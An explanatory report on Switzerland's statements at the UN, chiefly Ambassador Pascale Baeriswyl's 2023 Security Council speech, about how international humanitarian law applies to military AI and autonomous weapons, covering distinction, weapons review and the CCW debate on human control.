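# Pascale Baeriswyl and the Swiss position on international humanitarian law and military AI at the UN

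## Who Baeriswyl is, and what Switzerland told the UN about AI

Pascale Baeriswyl was Switzerland's ambassador to the United Nations in New York from June 2020 until 2026, and represented Switzerland on the UN Security Council in 2023 and 2024. On 18 July 2023, in the Council's first debate on artificial intelligence, she said that existing international law applies to AI, and that this includes international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. She also said that Switzerland supported UN work on prohibitions and restrictions for lethal autonomous weapons. These remarks were a few lines in a speech mostly about other things. Much of what Switzerland has told the UN about military AI comes from other officials or from unsigned papers.

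### The ambassador and the seat

A permanent representative heads a country's mission to the UN and speaks there on instructions from its government. Baeriswyl's statements to the Security Council were therefore Swiss policy. The Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA), Switzerland's foreign ministry, consulted the Federal Council, which is the Swiss government, and parliament's foreign affairs committees on all major decisions during the term, according to the FDFA's *Switzerland's seat on the UN Security Council* (2025).

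Switzerland joined the UN only in 2002 and first won a Security Council seat in June 2022, when the General Assembly elected it with 187 of 190 votes. The Council has five permanent members and ten that the Assembly elects for two-year terms, and its presidency rotates monthly. Switzerland held the presidency in May 2023 and October 2024. Its four priorities for the term, which did not include AI, were sustainable peace, the protection of civilians, climate security and a more effective Council.

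IHL, though, appears throughout the second. Switzerland is also the depositary of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, the core treaties of IHL, so it keeps the originals and registers the states that join. This role gives it no authority to settle what the treaties mean, but it helps explain why Swiss diplomats mention them so often. In May 2024 the Council adopted resolution 2730, a Swiss draft on protecting humanitarian and UN staff in war zones. That August, Switzerland took Council members to Geneva for the Conventions' 75th anniversary.

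IHL limits whom and what the parties to a war may attack, and by what means. It protects people who are not fighting, or no longer fighting, such as civilians, the wounded and prisoners. The rule of distinction allows parties to target only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage, and precaution requires parties to take every feasible step to spare civilians. These terms all leave room for interpretation. *International Humanitarian Law in the Security Council*, the Swiss FDFA's paper on lessons from the Council term, complains that states exploit that room, for instance by counting too many people as combatants or too little harm as incidental. Switzerland responds in the paper that IHL is a "protective, not a permissive body of law".

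Switzerland defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify and select targets and apply force to them without direct human intervention. Governments discuss such weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or limits particular weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a result. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) handles the work on autonomous weapons and drafts elements of a possible instrument.

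Baeriswyl trained as a lawyer. The Swiss FDFA's *Curriculum Vitae Pascale Baeriswyl* lists a law degree from Basel in 1994, a second degree in history, French literature and linguistics, and entry into the diplomatic service in 2000. She worked twice in the ministry's Directorate of International Law, becoming its deputy director after returning in 2013. In between, she led the political team at the Swiss mission in New York for five years. In September 2016 the Federal Council appointed her State Secretary, making her the first woman to hold the top post in the diplomatic service.

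She has since left New York, though some online biographies still place her there. In October 2025 the government announced that she would represent Switzerland at the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, and that Frank Grütter would succeed her at the UN (Swiss FDFA, *New Swiss ambassadors*, 2025). The foreign ministry called it a regular transfer (Swissinfo, *Swiss ambassador to UN appointed to Council of Europe*). Grütter presented his credentials to the UN Secretary-General on 8 May 2026 (Swissinfo, *New Swiss ambassador to UN seeks to strengthen International Geneva*). Baeriswyl's Strasbourg post began on 1 September.

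### The speech of 18 July 2023

The United Kingdom, which held the presidency that month, convened the debate. Secretary-General António Guterres spoke first, followed by two outside experts, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), lists "Mrs. Baeriswyl" as Switzerland's speaker. She spoke mostly in French, so the record gives her words in the UN's English translation.

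She opened with Ameca, a humanoid robot shown two weeks earlier at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, which had told a journalist that thousands of robots like it would soon be out "making a difference". Baeriswyl's theme was that the difference should be a good one. She described an analysis tool that the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich was building for the UN's crisis centre to explore how AI could help protect civilians and peacekeepers. She said AI could both spread disinformation and detect it. She then made three proposals.

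The first proposal was a common framework for everyone who develops or applies AI: governments, companies, civil society and researchers. Baeriswyl made the legal claim as part of this proposal. "AI does not exist in a normative vacuum", she said, and she named three bodies of law that already apply to it: the UN Charter, which governs when states may use force; IHL, which governs how they fight; and human rights. She treated this as settled and gave no legal argument for it.

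The next sentence, on weapons, is stronger in one English translation than in the other. In the UN's English, Switzerland "is committed to" all UN processes that reaffirm and clarify the law on AI and that, for lethal autonomous weapons, develop prohibitions and restrictions. The Swiss FDFA's *Briefing sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023) prints the French original with the ministry's own unofficial English translation, in which Switzerland "is involved in" those processes. "Is involved in" is probably closer, because the French is *s'engage dans*, which usually means taking an active part in something, while a pledge would more often be *s'engage à*. In either version, Baeriswyl was telling the Council that Switzerland wanted new rules for these weapons in addition to existing law and was working on them through the UN. Her pairing of prohibitions with restrictions also echoes the CCW's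 full title, which includes the phrase "prohibitions or restrictions".

Her second proposal was that AI must be human-centred. She borrowed Zeng's line that AI should never pretend to be human, and asked that ethical and inclusive considerations guide its development and use. She said governments, companies and individuals must all remain clearly responsible and accountable. Her third proposal was about data. She warned that AI trained on prejudiced data, or on data that do not match the place where people use it, "will offer us bad advice" on peace and security, and said both developers and users have a duty to prevent this.

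She proposed a modest role for the Council itself. It should watch how AI affects peace and security, encourage peace missions to use the technology responsibly, and follow the General Assembly on the legal framework. The last point matters because all UN members sit in the Assembly and none has a veto there.

Baeriswyl's speech does not use the phrase "human control" in any form, including "meaningful human control", a common slogan in the debate on autonomous weapons. The closest term is "human-centred", which she applied to AI in general. Other speakers that morning went further. Guterres wanted states to finish negotiations by 2026 on a binding ban on autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with IHL. Ecuador called for a prohibition wherever sufficient human control is impossible. Baeriswyl did not propose a deadline or a test for which weapons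 to ban, and she did not say that the new rules should be a treaty. She spoke five months before General Assembly resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons, so she could not have been responding to it.

The ministry's web summary (Swiss FDFA, 2023) does not reflect the speech accurately. It includes the point about existing law but omits autonomous weapons. It also includes a Swiss call for transparency about how AI works and what data it uses, which Baeriswyl did not make in those terms.

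### Six Swiss statements, 2021 to 2025

Five other Swiss statements in New York cover related ground, and not one of them carries Baeriswyl's name as speaker.

The earliest statement, which the Swiss FDFA put on its Council website, is also undated, but in it Switzerland describes itself as a candidate for the Council, which places it before June 2022. It was probably written for an informal "Arria-formula" meeting on emerging technologies on 17 May 2021, which is listed in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council. A remark that the General Assembly had "just reaffirmed" that international law applies to cyberspace fits that spring. Baeriswyl was running the mission by then and may well have read the statement out, but Arria-formula meetings leave no verbatim record, so it can be attributed only to Switzerland.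 The same applies to the Swiss FDFA's text for the Arria-formula meeting on AI and disinformation of 19 December 2023.

The records show who spoke for Switzerland at the next two meetings. On 21 October 2024, during the second Swiss presidency, Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis chaired the UN Security Council's *9753rd meeting* (2024) and gave the national statement himself. Baeriswyl's office had circulated the concept paper on 1 October. On 19 December 2024, Thomas Gürber spoke for Switzerland, according to the UN Security Council's record of that day. The heading of the Swiss text, the Swiss FDFA's *Déclaration de la Suisse* (2024), gives his title as State Secretary, but he was Deputy State Secretary, as the Swiss FDFA's summary of the debate states. He has since become Switzerland's permanent representative in Geneva, according to UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Switzerland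 Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (2026).

The last statement is the Swiss FDFA's *Déclaration de la Suisse* (2025), for an open debate in which states outside the Council could also speak. It is dated 25 September 2025 and does not name a speaker. The date matches the resumed session in the official recording, the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

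| Date | Speaker | On human control | On autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2021 (probable) | No name given | Necessary for autonomous weapons | Only the demand for human control |
| 18 July 2023 | Pascale Baeriswyl | Nothing | Prohibitions and restrictions |
| 19 December 2023 | No name given | Nothing | Nothing |
| 21 October 2024 | Ignazio Cassis | An open question about fast decisions in war | Nothing |
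| 19 December 2024 | Thomas Gürber | Essential for AI systems in general | Nothing |
| 25 September 2025 | No name given | The speed of AI can defy it | Nothing |

Switzerland's legal position hardly changed. In 2021 it wanted new technologies to comply fully with international law. Gürber stated the position most firmly in December 2024, saying that technology changes very fast but the legal framework around it is "immutable" and "fully applicable to AI". In September 2025 Switzerland denied that there is a "legal vacuum", as Baeriswyl had earlier denied a "normative vacuum", and added that each country can already act under existing law.

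Cassis is the odd one out. He spoke about AI combined with neurotechnology, meaning devices that link brains to machines, and asked "how to ensure the applicability of the Geneva Conventions" once such systems make very fast decisions possible. Read strictly, that puts in doubt what Baeriswyl had called settled. He was probably asking how to make sure that armies obey the Conventions, since a few sentences later he asked how states can ensure adherence to IHL. The September 2025 text contains a small concession of its own. Switzerland praised the Council of Europe's AI convention for aiming to fill legal gaps that fast technical progress might open. So there is no vacuum, but there may be gaps. (That convention leaves national defence outside its scope, so it fills none on the battlefield.)

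Switzerland did get the whole Council to agree on one text. It proposed a draft presidential statement ahead of the October 2024 meeting, according to Security Council Report's *Briefing on "Anticipating the Impact of Scientific Developments"* (2024), and the members adopted the result unanimously, according to UN Press' *At Security Council Briefing, Experts Voice Concern over Impact of Scientific Developments*. The adopted text, the UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024), has little substance. Its only line on the law is that scientific developments "must be consistent with international law", with the UN Charter as the only example. It does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", "humanitarian law" or "weapon". In the last paragraph, the Council commits to taking scientific advances into account more systematically, "where appropriate"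 and in line with its mandate. Swiss diplomats later cited this commitment as the Council's "determination", without the qualifiers.

A presidential statement needs the consent of all fifteen Council members, which may be why this one is so general. Two months later, Russia told the Council that it was not a suitable place to deal with AI at all, and that military questions belonged in forums such as the GGE. The statement is evidence that the Council will take an interest in science, but not that it shares the Swiss view of AI and IHL.

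Human control appears less consistently in the Swiss statements than the law does. The 2021 statement has the plainest wording of the six: "human control is necessary concerning autonomous weapon systems" to conform with IHL and to meet ethical concerns. Baeriswyl left it out of her July 2023 speech, probably because she had a few minutes and a wide subject. It returned in December 2024, no longer tied to weapons, when Gürber called it essential, alongside human rights checks, in developing and deploying AI of any kind. The French has *contrôle humain* where the ministry's unofficial English has "human oversight", which is weaker because someone can oversee a system without being able to stop it.

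In September 2025, Switzerland added an account of how control might fail. Baeriswyl had named speed in 2023 as one reason AI is a challenge, and Cassis had worried about "ultra-fast decision-making". Switzerland now said that the speed of AI-based decisions "can defy human control", and that relying on AI too much, or controlling it too little, is dangerous when force is involved. It also stated two of Baeriswyl's other concerns more strongly. She had said that clear responsibility must be maintained, and Switzerland now warned that responsibility for unlawful or harmful results may be unclear. She had also described biased data leading to bad advice on keeping the peace. By 2025 the concern was that undetected bias could impair the judgement of the people who answer for the outcome.

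Despite the warnings, the six statements present AI mainly as something that Switzerland is good at and wants the UN to use. Each advertises a Swiss project: a search-and-rescue drone in 2021; the Zurich analysis tool and then a hate-speech detector in 2023; a science-forecasting centre in Geneva and an AI tool for analysing Council meetings in 2024; and in 2025 the language model Apertus, with about 40 per cent of its training data in languages other than English.

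Switzerland's statements stopped mentioning autonomous weapons. Of the six, only the 2021 statement and Baeriswyl's speech mention them, and only hers calls for new prohibitions. The omission does not suggest that Switzerland changed its position, because Baeriswyl told the Council to follow the General Assembly on legal questions, and Switzerland has argued for new rules there and in the GGE.

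## How existing law applies to military AI

When Baeriswyl told the Security Council in 2023 that IHL already applies to AI, she did not explain why. IHL regulates what the parties to a war and their fighters do, and most of its rules do not mention any technology. A commander who may not shell a market may not send an AI-guided drone into it either. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, sets out the reasoning in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). The ICRC argues that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so human beings have to apply the law for them, and that some duties fall expressly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Machines can carry out technical tasks, but in the ICRC's view a human always makes the decision to launch and remains accountable for it.

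Hardly any government disputes that international humanitarian law (IHL) places its obligations on people. Russia (2026), which opposes new rules, also writes that the requirements of IHL "apply to humans rather than to machines". What the rules require of a commander using a particular piece of software is much less settled.

Switzerland's fullest account of how existing law applies to military AI is an unsigned five-page paper from 2025. The paper responded to General Assembly resolution 79/239, which invited states to send the Secretary-General their views on AI in the military domain. Switzerland wrote that military AI must comply fully with the UN Charter, IHL and human rights law. Besides weapons, the paper covers surveillance, logistics and training systems, as well as decision-support tools, which analyse data and recommend a course of action to a commander.

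Two of the Swiss examples concern how a war might start. In one, a "black-box" tool recommends aggressive action in a fast-moving crisis without giving reasons, and commanders either follow bad advice blindly or lose critical time questioning it. In the other, a system that monitors an opponent misclassifies routine troop movements as hostile, and the state relying on it strikes first. Switzerland presents these mainly as risks of escalation, but the second also raises a legal problem. The UN Charter allows a state to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. States disagree about how imminent an attack must be before a state may act in self-defence, but none of the competing interpretations treats routine troop movements as an attack because software classified them as hostile.

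### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are. This presumption is in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the modern rules on attacks. The people who plan, order or carry out the attack must judge whether the person is a civilian.

Some targets are easy to classify. Missiles, military radars and warships are military by nature, and the ICRC says that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only against objects like these, mostly where there are no civilians and with an operator who can intervene. Such a weapon matches sensor readings, such as a radar signature, to a general profile of the target. People are harder to classify. It becomes unlawful to attack a fighter who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. That change can happen within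 seconds, and the fighter may look much the same to a sensor. Switzerland says in its submission that AI may identify people or objects from its training data, but that the law also calls for an understanding of context and for value judgements, which AI finds difficult. This could lead to unlawful strikes. ICRC (2026) warns that armed forces are moving beyond the easy cases by loosening the limits on where, and against what, they use autonomous weapons.

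The commander has to judge proportionality before the attack, weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage on the information reasonably available. Software can help with part of this, such as modelling a weapon's effects or estimating how many people are in a building. But there is no common unit for comparing dead civilians with a destroyed command post, so any program that assesses proportionality relies on a weighting that somebody chose. With an autonomous weapon, the commander makes the assessment when activating it, but the weapon may apply force much later. The assessment would be out of date if, for example, a bus had stopped beside the target in the meantime.

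The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. AI can expand or reduce what is feasible. Switzerland wants armed forces to use it to detect civilians and improve risk assessments, and an army that has a reliable tool for this would find it hard to justify not using it.

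AI can also produce targets faster than anyone can check them. In *UN Security Council*, the ICRC's statement to the Council's open debate on AI in September 2025, its chief legal officer, Cordula Droege, warned that the speed and scale of decision-support tools could lead to "simple rubber-stamping". She said automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, makes the risk worse. Droege also noted that autonomous weapons can operate where communications are cut. In that case, nobody may be able to call off an attack.

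### An illustration: the classifier

In a hypothetical example, an army runs a classifier on all 1,000 people in an area, 20 of whom are fighters. The classifier flags 95 per cent of the fighters (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians (its false-positive rate).

| | Fighters | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 931 | 932 |
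| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The classifier is right about 950 of the 1,000 people, so its maker could truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate. But only 19 of the 68 people it flags, or about 28 per cent, are fighters. Civilians outnumber fighters by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among civilians produces more flags than a high success rate among fighters. If half the people in the area were fighters, the same classifier would flag 475 fighters and 25 civilians, and 95 per cent of its flags would be correct. To reach that percentage in the original area, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent.

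IHL does not set a percentage at which a person becomes a lawful target. But someone who is more likely than not a civilian is clearly a case of doubt, so the rule of distinction requires the commander to keep presuming that each flagged person is a civilian. The commander also cannot weigh the 49 civilians as incidental harm against the value of killing 19 fighters. Incidental harm is harm to civilians from an attack on a lawful target, and here the civilians would themselves be the targets.

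The rule on precautions requires the commander to treat the flags as leads. The commander must find out how the maker measured the error rates and on what population, look for a different kind of evidence about each person, and hold fire where doubt remains. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 18 fighters and two or three civilians, raising the share of fighters from 28 to 88 per cent, but only if its errors are independent of the first check's. An analyst who looks at the same phone records as the classifier will tend to repeat its errors, and one who approves every flag leaves the share unchanged.

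In Swissinfo's *We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons* (2024), ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds said that lawyers examining a real case of this kind could ask whether it was reasonable for the commander to rely on the system's output, and whether the commander took all feasible precautions. A commander who knew the 28 per cent figure could not reasonably have relied on the flag alone, and one who never asked for the figure would struggle to show that they had taken all feasible precautions.

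The same article cites press reports, based on Israeli intelligence sources, that the Israeli army's "Lavender" software identified up to 37,000 potential targets in Gaza with an error margin of 10 per cent. Swissinfo does not specify what the margin measures. If it is the share of the list that was wrong, up to 3,700 people did not belong on it. (Hinds declined to discuss particular conflicts, as the ICRC usually does.)

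Switzerland's submission warns that "overly permissive legal interpretations" could become part of a system's design or training data, such as a broader definition of lawful targets or a higher threshold for acceptable incidental harm. At scale, it says, such readings could gradually undermine the protective purpose of IHL. Swiss diplomats had already complained about states that stretch the law in these ways, but software makes this harder to notice. Suppose the people who labelled the training data had counted every adult man near a weapons store as a fighter. The classifier would flag such men, and a test against the same labels would count each flag as a success, so the reported error rate would be low. A lax label affects every unit that uses the system, whereas one officer's lax reading of the law affects only that officer's attacks. A superior can correct the officer, but commanders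 may not know that the label is there.

### Weapons review

The three rules on attacks bind commanders in the field, while Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies much earlier. It requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

The Swiss Federal Council's *The Implementation of International Humanitarian Law by Switzerland* (2024) describes how Switzerland reviews whether new weapons are lawful. A 2018 ordinance assigns the review to the "Law of Armed Conflict" section of the Armed Forces Staff, which must assess weapons independently and have access to the relevant documents. Before anyone designs the weapon, the section identifies the applicable law and determines whether the weapon can comply with it. Before the army develops or buys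 the weapon, the section assesses whether soldiers can use it lawfully, and sets conditions if necessary. Before the weapon enters service, there is a final check that the regulations, engagement concepts and training meet the law's requirements. The report's account of the procedure gives no example of a weapon that passed or failed.

This procedure does not suit AI well. The ordinance defines a weapon system as any means designed to kill, injure or temporarily incapacitate people, or to destroy, damage or disable objects. A program that recommends targets does none of these things itself, so it may fall outside the definition, although Article 36 is broader and also covers any "means or method of warfare". For special studies, the Federal Council mentions experts in medicine, physics, chemistry and environmental protection, but assessing the classifier described above requires a statistician.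 The last stage of the review takes place before the weapon enters service, but later updates change its software.

To address the last problem, Switzerland proposes in its 2025 submission that states test military AI under realistic conditions, and validate and formally approve it again when they modify it. It does not say whether the Swiss army already does this. Realistic testing is difficult. The ICRC points out that enemies hack, spoof and deceive weapons, which makes autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

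States also conduct their own weapons reviews, and do so fairly privately. The campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, wrote in 2016 that only a small minority of states were known to conduct them. Russia stresses that the article does not explain how to carry out a review or oblige states to disclose the results, and it regards this as useful flexibility. The Federal Council had also noted the lack of instructions in an August 2020 report, which Konstandakis excerpts in *Switzerland, Voluntary Report on Implementation of IHL*, a teaching case. Two states could currently review the same AI weapon and reach opposite conclusions without finding out. Switzerland would like reviews to be more uniform. It submitted a paper on review mechanisms to the GGE with the Netherlands in 2017, and it supports the development of standard methods and test protocols, according to the Swiss FDFA's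 *Conventional weapons*. It also argues that states outside the Protocol have a general duty to check new weapons, because they have promised to respect the Geneva Conventions and must keep their treaties in good faith.

### Detention and occupation

Most of the debate on military AI is about attacks, but Switzerland's submission also covers detention, internment, and crowd control and public security in occupied territory, all of which have their own IHL rules. An occupying power, for example, may intern civilians only for imperative reasons of security, and the Fourth Geneva Convention gives them a right of appeal. If an officer interns someone because of a risk score that nobody can explain, an appeal body has little to examine. Droege called the prospect of algorithms making such decisions "Kafkaesque". Switzerland's insistence on human rights law probably has its greatest practical effect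 on these tasks, because they resemble policing more than combat.

### Whether existing law is enough

Switzerland used to rely on existing law more heavily than it does now. In 2017 it submitted a working paper, *A "compliance-based" approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The Swiss foreign-policy think tank foraus quotes the paper's central demand, that such weapons "must remain in compliance with existing international law", particularly IHL in armed conflict. The same year, the Federal Council rejected a ban as "premature" because it might also cover systems that help prevent collateral damage. In March 2019, according to Swissinfo, Switzerland still considered a political declaration the most promising way forward.

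foraus objected that the drafters of IHL had never imagined a "killer robot gone rogue", and that nobody might answer for its crimes. This is half right. The state that deploys the weapon remains bound by the law whatever the weapon does. But a war crime usually requires intent and knowledge, and when a weapon malfunctions there may be no individual who had either.

By 2020 the Federal Council was saying that it had "no doubt" that IHL applies to new weapons, and that the challenge was knowing how to use them consistently with IHL. Governments that agree that IHL applies can still draw opposite conclusions about how to comply with it.

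In its 2025 submission under resolution 79/239, Russia describes existing law, including IHL, as "fully applicable" to weapons with AI, a phrase Gürber had used for Switzerland in December 2024. It concludes that there are no convincing reasons to introduce new restrictions or adapt the law, and that faithfully implementing existing rules can address the concerns. Russia had told the GGE in 2021 that existing regulation was "sufficient". It also argues that AI can make fewer errors than a human operator and guide weapons more accurately. If so, restrictions could lead to more civilian deaths. Switzerland accepts that AI may improve precision, so the two governments differ less about the technology than about whether states can be left to apply the law on their own.

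Russia's June 2026 paper weakens its case against restrictions. Russia still calls them premature, but it now says that a "unified and clear understanding" of how existing rules work in practice is a "necessary precondition" for states to fulfil their obligations. It also says that international discussion is at its very beginning. If both statements are true, states do not yet have what they need to comply. Russia would probably reply that the GGE can reach a shared understanding by consensus and that such an understanding is not a new rule.

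Switzerland counts human rights law as part of the existing law that applies to military AI, while Russia thinks it "counterproductive" to bring human rights law into the discussion. Switzerland also says that military AI must be reliable and explainable, and presents these principles as "flowing from" the legal framework. Russia calls them subjective and non-legal. Switzerland has the better argument on reliability. The rule of proportionality already depends on it, because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot judge whether the civilian harm would be excessive. The case for explainability is less clear, since a commander might know from long testing how a system behaves without knowing why.

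In May 2024, Switzerland told the Secretary-General that states need to continue the "codification and progressive development" of the law on autonomous weapons, in reply to the view that existing law is enough (Switzerland, 2024). Codification means writing down more precisely the rules that already bind states, and progressive development means adding to them. Switzerland is more tentative about new rules for other military AI. In 2025 it asked for further study of whether additional rules are necessary, useful and feasible, and supported new norms "where needed".

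The ICRC's position is similar but more urgent. Hinds said that IHL applies to any weapon, so in that sense there is "no regulatory gap", but she also called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. These statements are consistent because a rule can apply to a weapon and still be too general to guide an engineer who has to decide what the weapon may do. Hinds wanted the new rules to guide industry and developers as well as armies. Droege asked the Council for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons as soon as possible. For other military AI, she asked states to preserve human control and judgement in decisions that put people's lives and dignity at risk.

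Droege also attacked the claim that AI will make war more humane. She said promoters had described chemical weapons as more benign than artillery in the First World War, and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets in the 1980s. The ICRC has seen "the most widespread and indiscriminate devastation" in today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts. This is a good reason to distrust the promoters, but it is weaker evidence about AI itself because it does not separate the effect of the software from the effect of the orders given to the armies using it.

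In the same debate, Switzerland called the Council of Europe's AI convention "a good example" for its binding standards on transparency and non-discrimination, according to the Swiss FDFA's text. Article 3(4) excludes military uses of AI from the convention: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention" (Council of Europe, 2024). States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law.

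The European Commission (2025) links the convention's defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which keeps defence outside the organisation's remit. The exclusion therefore does not show that the drafters thought military AI needed no rules. Switzerland cited the convention as an example of inclusive governance and did not claim that it applied on the battlefield. The convention is at most a model for how to draft rules for military AI, since its drafters took existing general rights and set out in binding form what they require of people who build and use AI.

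## What human control requires

Someone who launches an autonomous weapon usually does not know exactly what it will hit. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the environment triggers such a weapon, and the user "does not know or choose the specific target". Under IHL, a person is still expected to judge beforehand whether the attack will be lawful. Switzerland argued in May 2024 that humans must ensure that any weapon they use conforms to the law, so they have to exert some control over an autonomous weapon, or embed that control, at the appropriate stages of the weapon's life.

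The ICRC told the GGE's final session, in September 2026, that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. It said this means people must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. An artillery crew, for example, cannot recall a shell, but it knows roughly where the shell will land and how big the blast will be.

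Software makes this kind of foresight harder. According to the United Nations transcript of a later sitting, Pakistan told the GGE that a commander can anticipate a weapon's effects only if its behaviour is predictable, and can rely on that forecast only if the weapon behaves the same way each time. To hold anyone accountable afterwards, investigators must also be able to trace and explain what the weapon did. The Swiss FDFA similarly wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can attribute to a responsible commander.

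Some governments deny that human control is a legal requirement. Turkey told the GGE that it is not a rule of customary law, the unwritten law that arises from what states consistently do because they believe they must. The United States agreed, and described control and judgement as parts of complying with IHL that have no legal status of their own (both statements are in the UN transcript of the morning debate). The ICRC replied that it was not proposing a new rule, since existing rules already require users to limit a weapon's effects. On either view, a commander who fires a weapon with unforeseeable effects into a town breaks the law. The dispute matters more when an attack happens to harm no civilians, because launching the weapon without human control could still be a violation if such control is a standard in its own right.

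### From "meaningful" to "control and human judgement"

CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to some proponents of a ban on autonomous weapons, and many states in the CCW took it up. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) attribute its success partly to "constructive ambiguity": anyone can understand it, and it lets diplomats avoid arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins. They also acknowledge that it leaves open what makes control meaningful, which is a serious drawback in a legal text.

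The GGE moved on to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) still used this wording in December 2025, and a group of states had noted "growing convergence" around it in *CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025). "Context-appropriate" allows the measures to differ between, for example, a missile defence system at sea and a drone over a city. Sweden said in September 2026 that this wording was already a compromise for many states. The United States opposed both phrases, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

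Switzerland's wording on human control also changed. In a statement during Switzerland's candidacy, the Swiss FDFA called human control "necessary". In March 2022, Switzerland presented a joint paper to the GGE on behalf of 23 states (Switzerland 2022). The paper stated that people must make decisions to use force, control their weapons and answer for the result. It described weapons that select and engage targets without any human control as unlawful. In May 2024, Switzerland asked for a sufficient degree and type of human control. By 2025, it was using "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and applying the phrase to critical military decisions "from the board room to the battlefield".

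None of these four texts contains the phrase "meaningful human control". The omission probably indicates little about Swiss policy. Human Rights Watch is one of the campaign's founders, and even its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the phrase as one of two alternatives and puts substance before wording.

A separate dispute concerned whether control over these weapons is part of existing law. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the GGE's chair moved the concept in the updated rolling text from the section on existing IHL to the one on obligations specific to autonomous weapons.

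At the final session, governments argued about where to put the word "human". The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement" because some delegations found "human" directly before "control" ambiguous. Israel supported the change, saying that people could easily read the old phrase as ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. The United States said that the GGE had never agreed on the term "human control" and that armed forces had built automated controls into weapons for decades. Portugal objected that the new order might allow control with no human in the loop. The order matters in practice because, if control need not be human, a software boundary that keeps a drone inside a set area counts as control, and a person has to supply only the judgement behind it.

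Switzerland accepted a good deal of this. Its delegation told the GGE that control may be direct or indirect, that people may exercise it through measures taken before or during use, and that a text everyone could accept would not imply constant supervision. But it set two conditions: a human must always judge whether using the weapon would comply with IHL in the circumstances, and control must give that judgement a practical effect on how the weapon operates. The delegation said a prior assessment alone is not enough, because someone must implement the technical and operational measures. This is the clearest Swiss account of the purpose of human control, and it is compatible with any of the rival phrases.

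The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, In den Bosch later described the report's requirement of control and human judgement as a way to ensure compliance with the international law of armed conflict. Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript of the last day. Russia calls human control important for compliance but wants each state to choose its form. Outside the GGE, the ICRC still uses the older phrase, urging states in the title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

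### Control across a weapon's life

Switzerland's 2025 submission follows military AI from design to disposal, and names autonomous weapons among the high-risk systems that most need this treatment. Developers should train a system on representative data of high quality, with as little bias as possible. They exert a great deal of control at this stage, since they determine what the weapon will treat as a target. Realistic testing comes next. (The GGE was warier about realism. In den Bosch said its draft had come to limit testing to simulations, so that battlefields would not become testing grounds.)

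At deployment, when the commander becomes involved, the 2022 joint paper suggests limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. Switzerland also says that states must put AI only into chains of command where humans can maintain their judgement. During operation, people should monitor the system and be able to intervene, and the 2022 paper adds that operators must be "informed and empowered" to control it. Operators are not empowered if they can see that something is wrong but need a superior's permission to stop the weapon.

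Switzerland wants updates to be subject to strict version control as well as renewed approval. A weapon that changes its own settings is harder to manage. Italy told the GGE that a human should be involved in significant changes to mission parameters, because a system that keeps learning after activation could otherwise modify them and attack something unintended. Turkey worried that too broad a rule would disable weapons that must defend themselves or finish a mission while an enemy jams their communications. Switzerland also wants armed forces to disable or archive retired systems securely so that nobody can misuse them or activate them by accident.

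Human control over a weapon's design cannot replace human control over its use. An engineer can make a weapon very good at recognising tanks without knowing who will be standing beside a particular tank two years later. The commander using the weapon may know that, but cannot rewrite its software at that stage.

### An illustration: the loitering weapon

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin et al., 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and SIPRI, groups practical measures into limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings, and control through the operator. The Swiss foreign ministry says the study drew on Swiss contributions.

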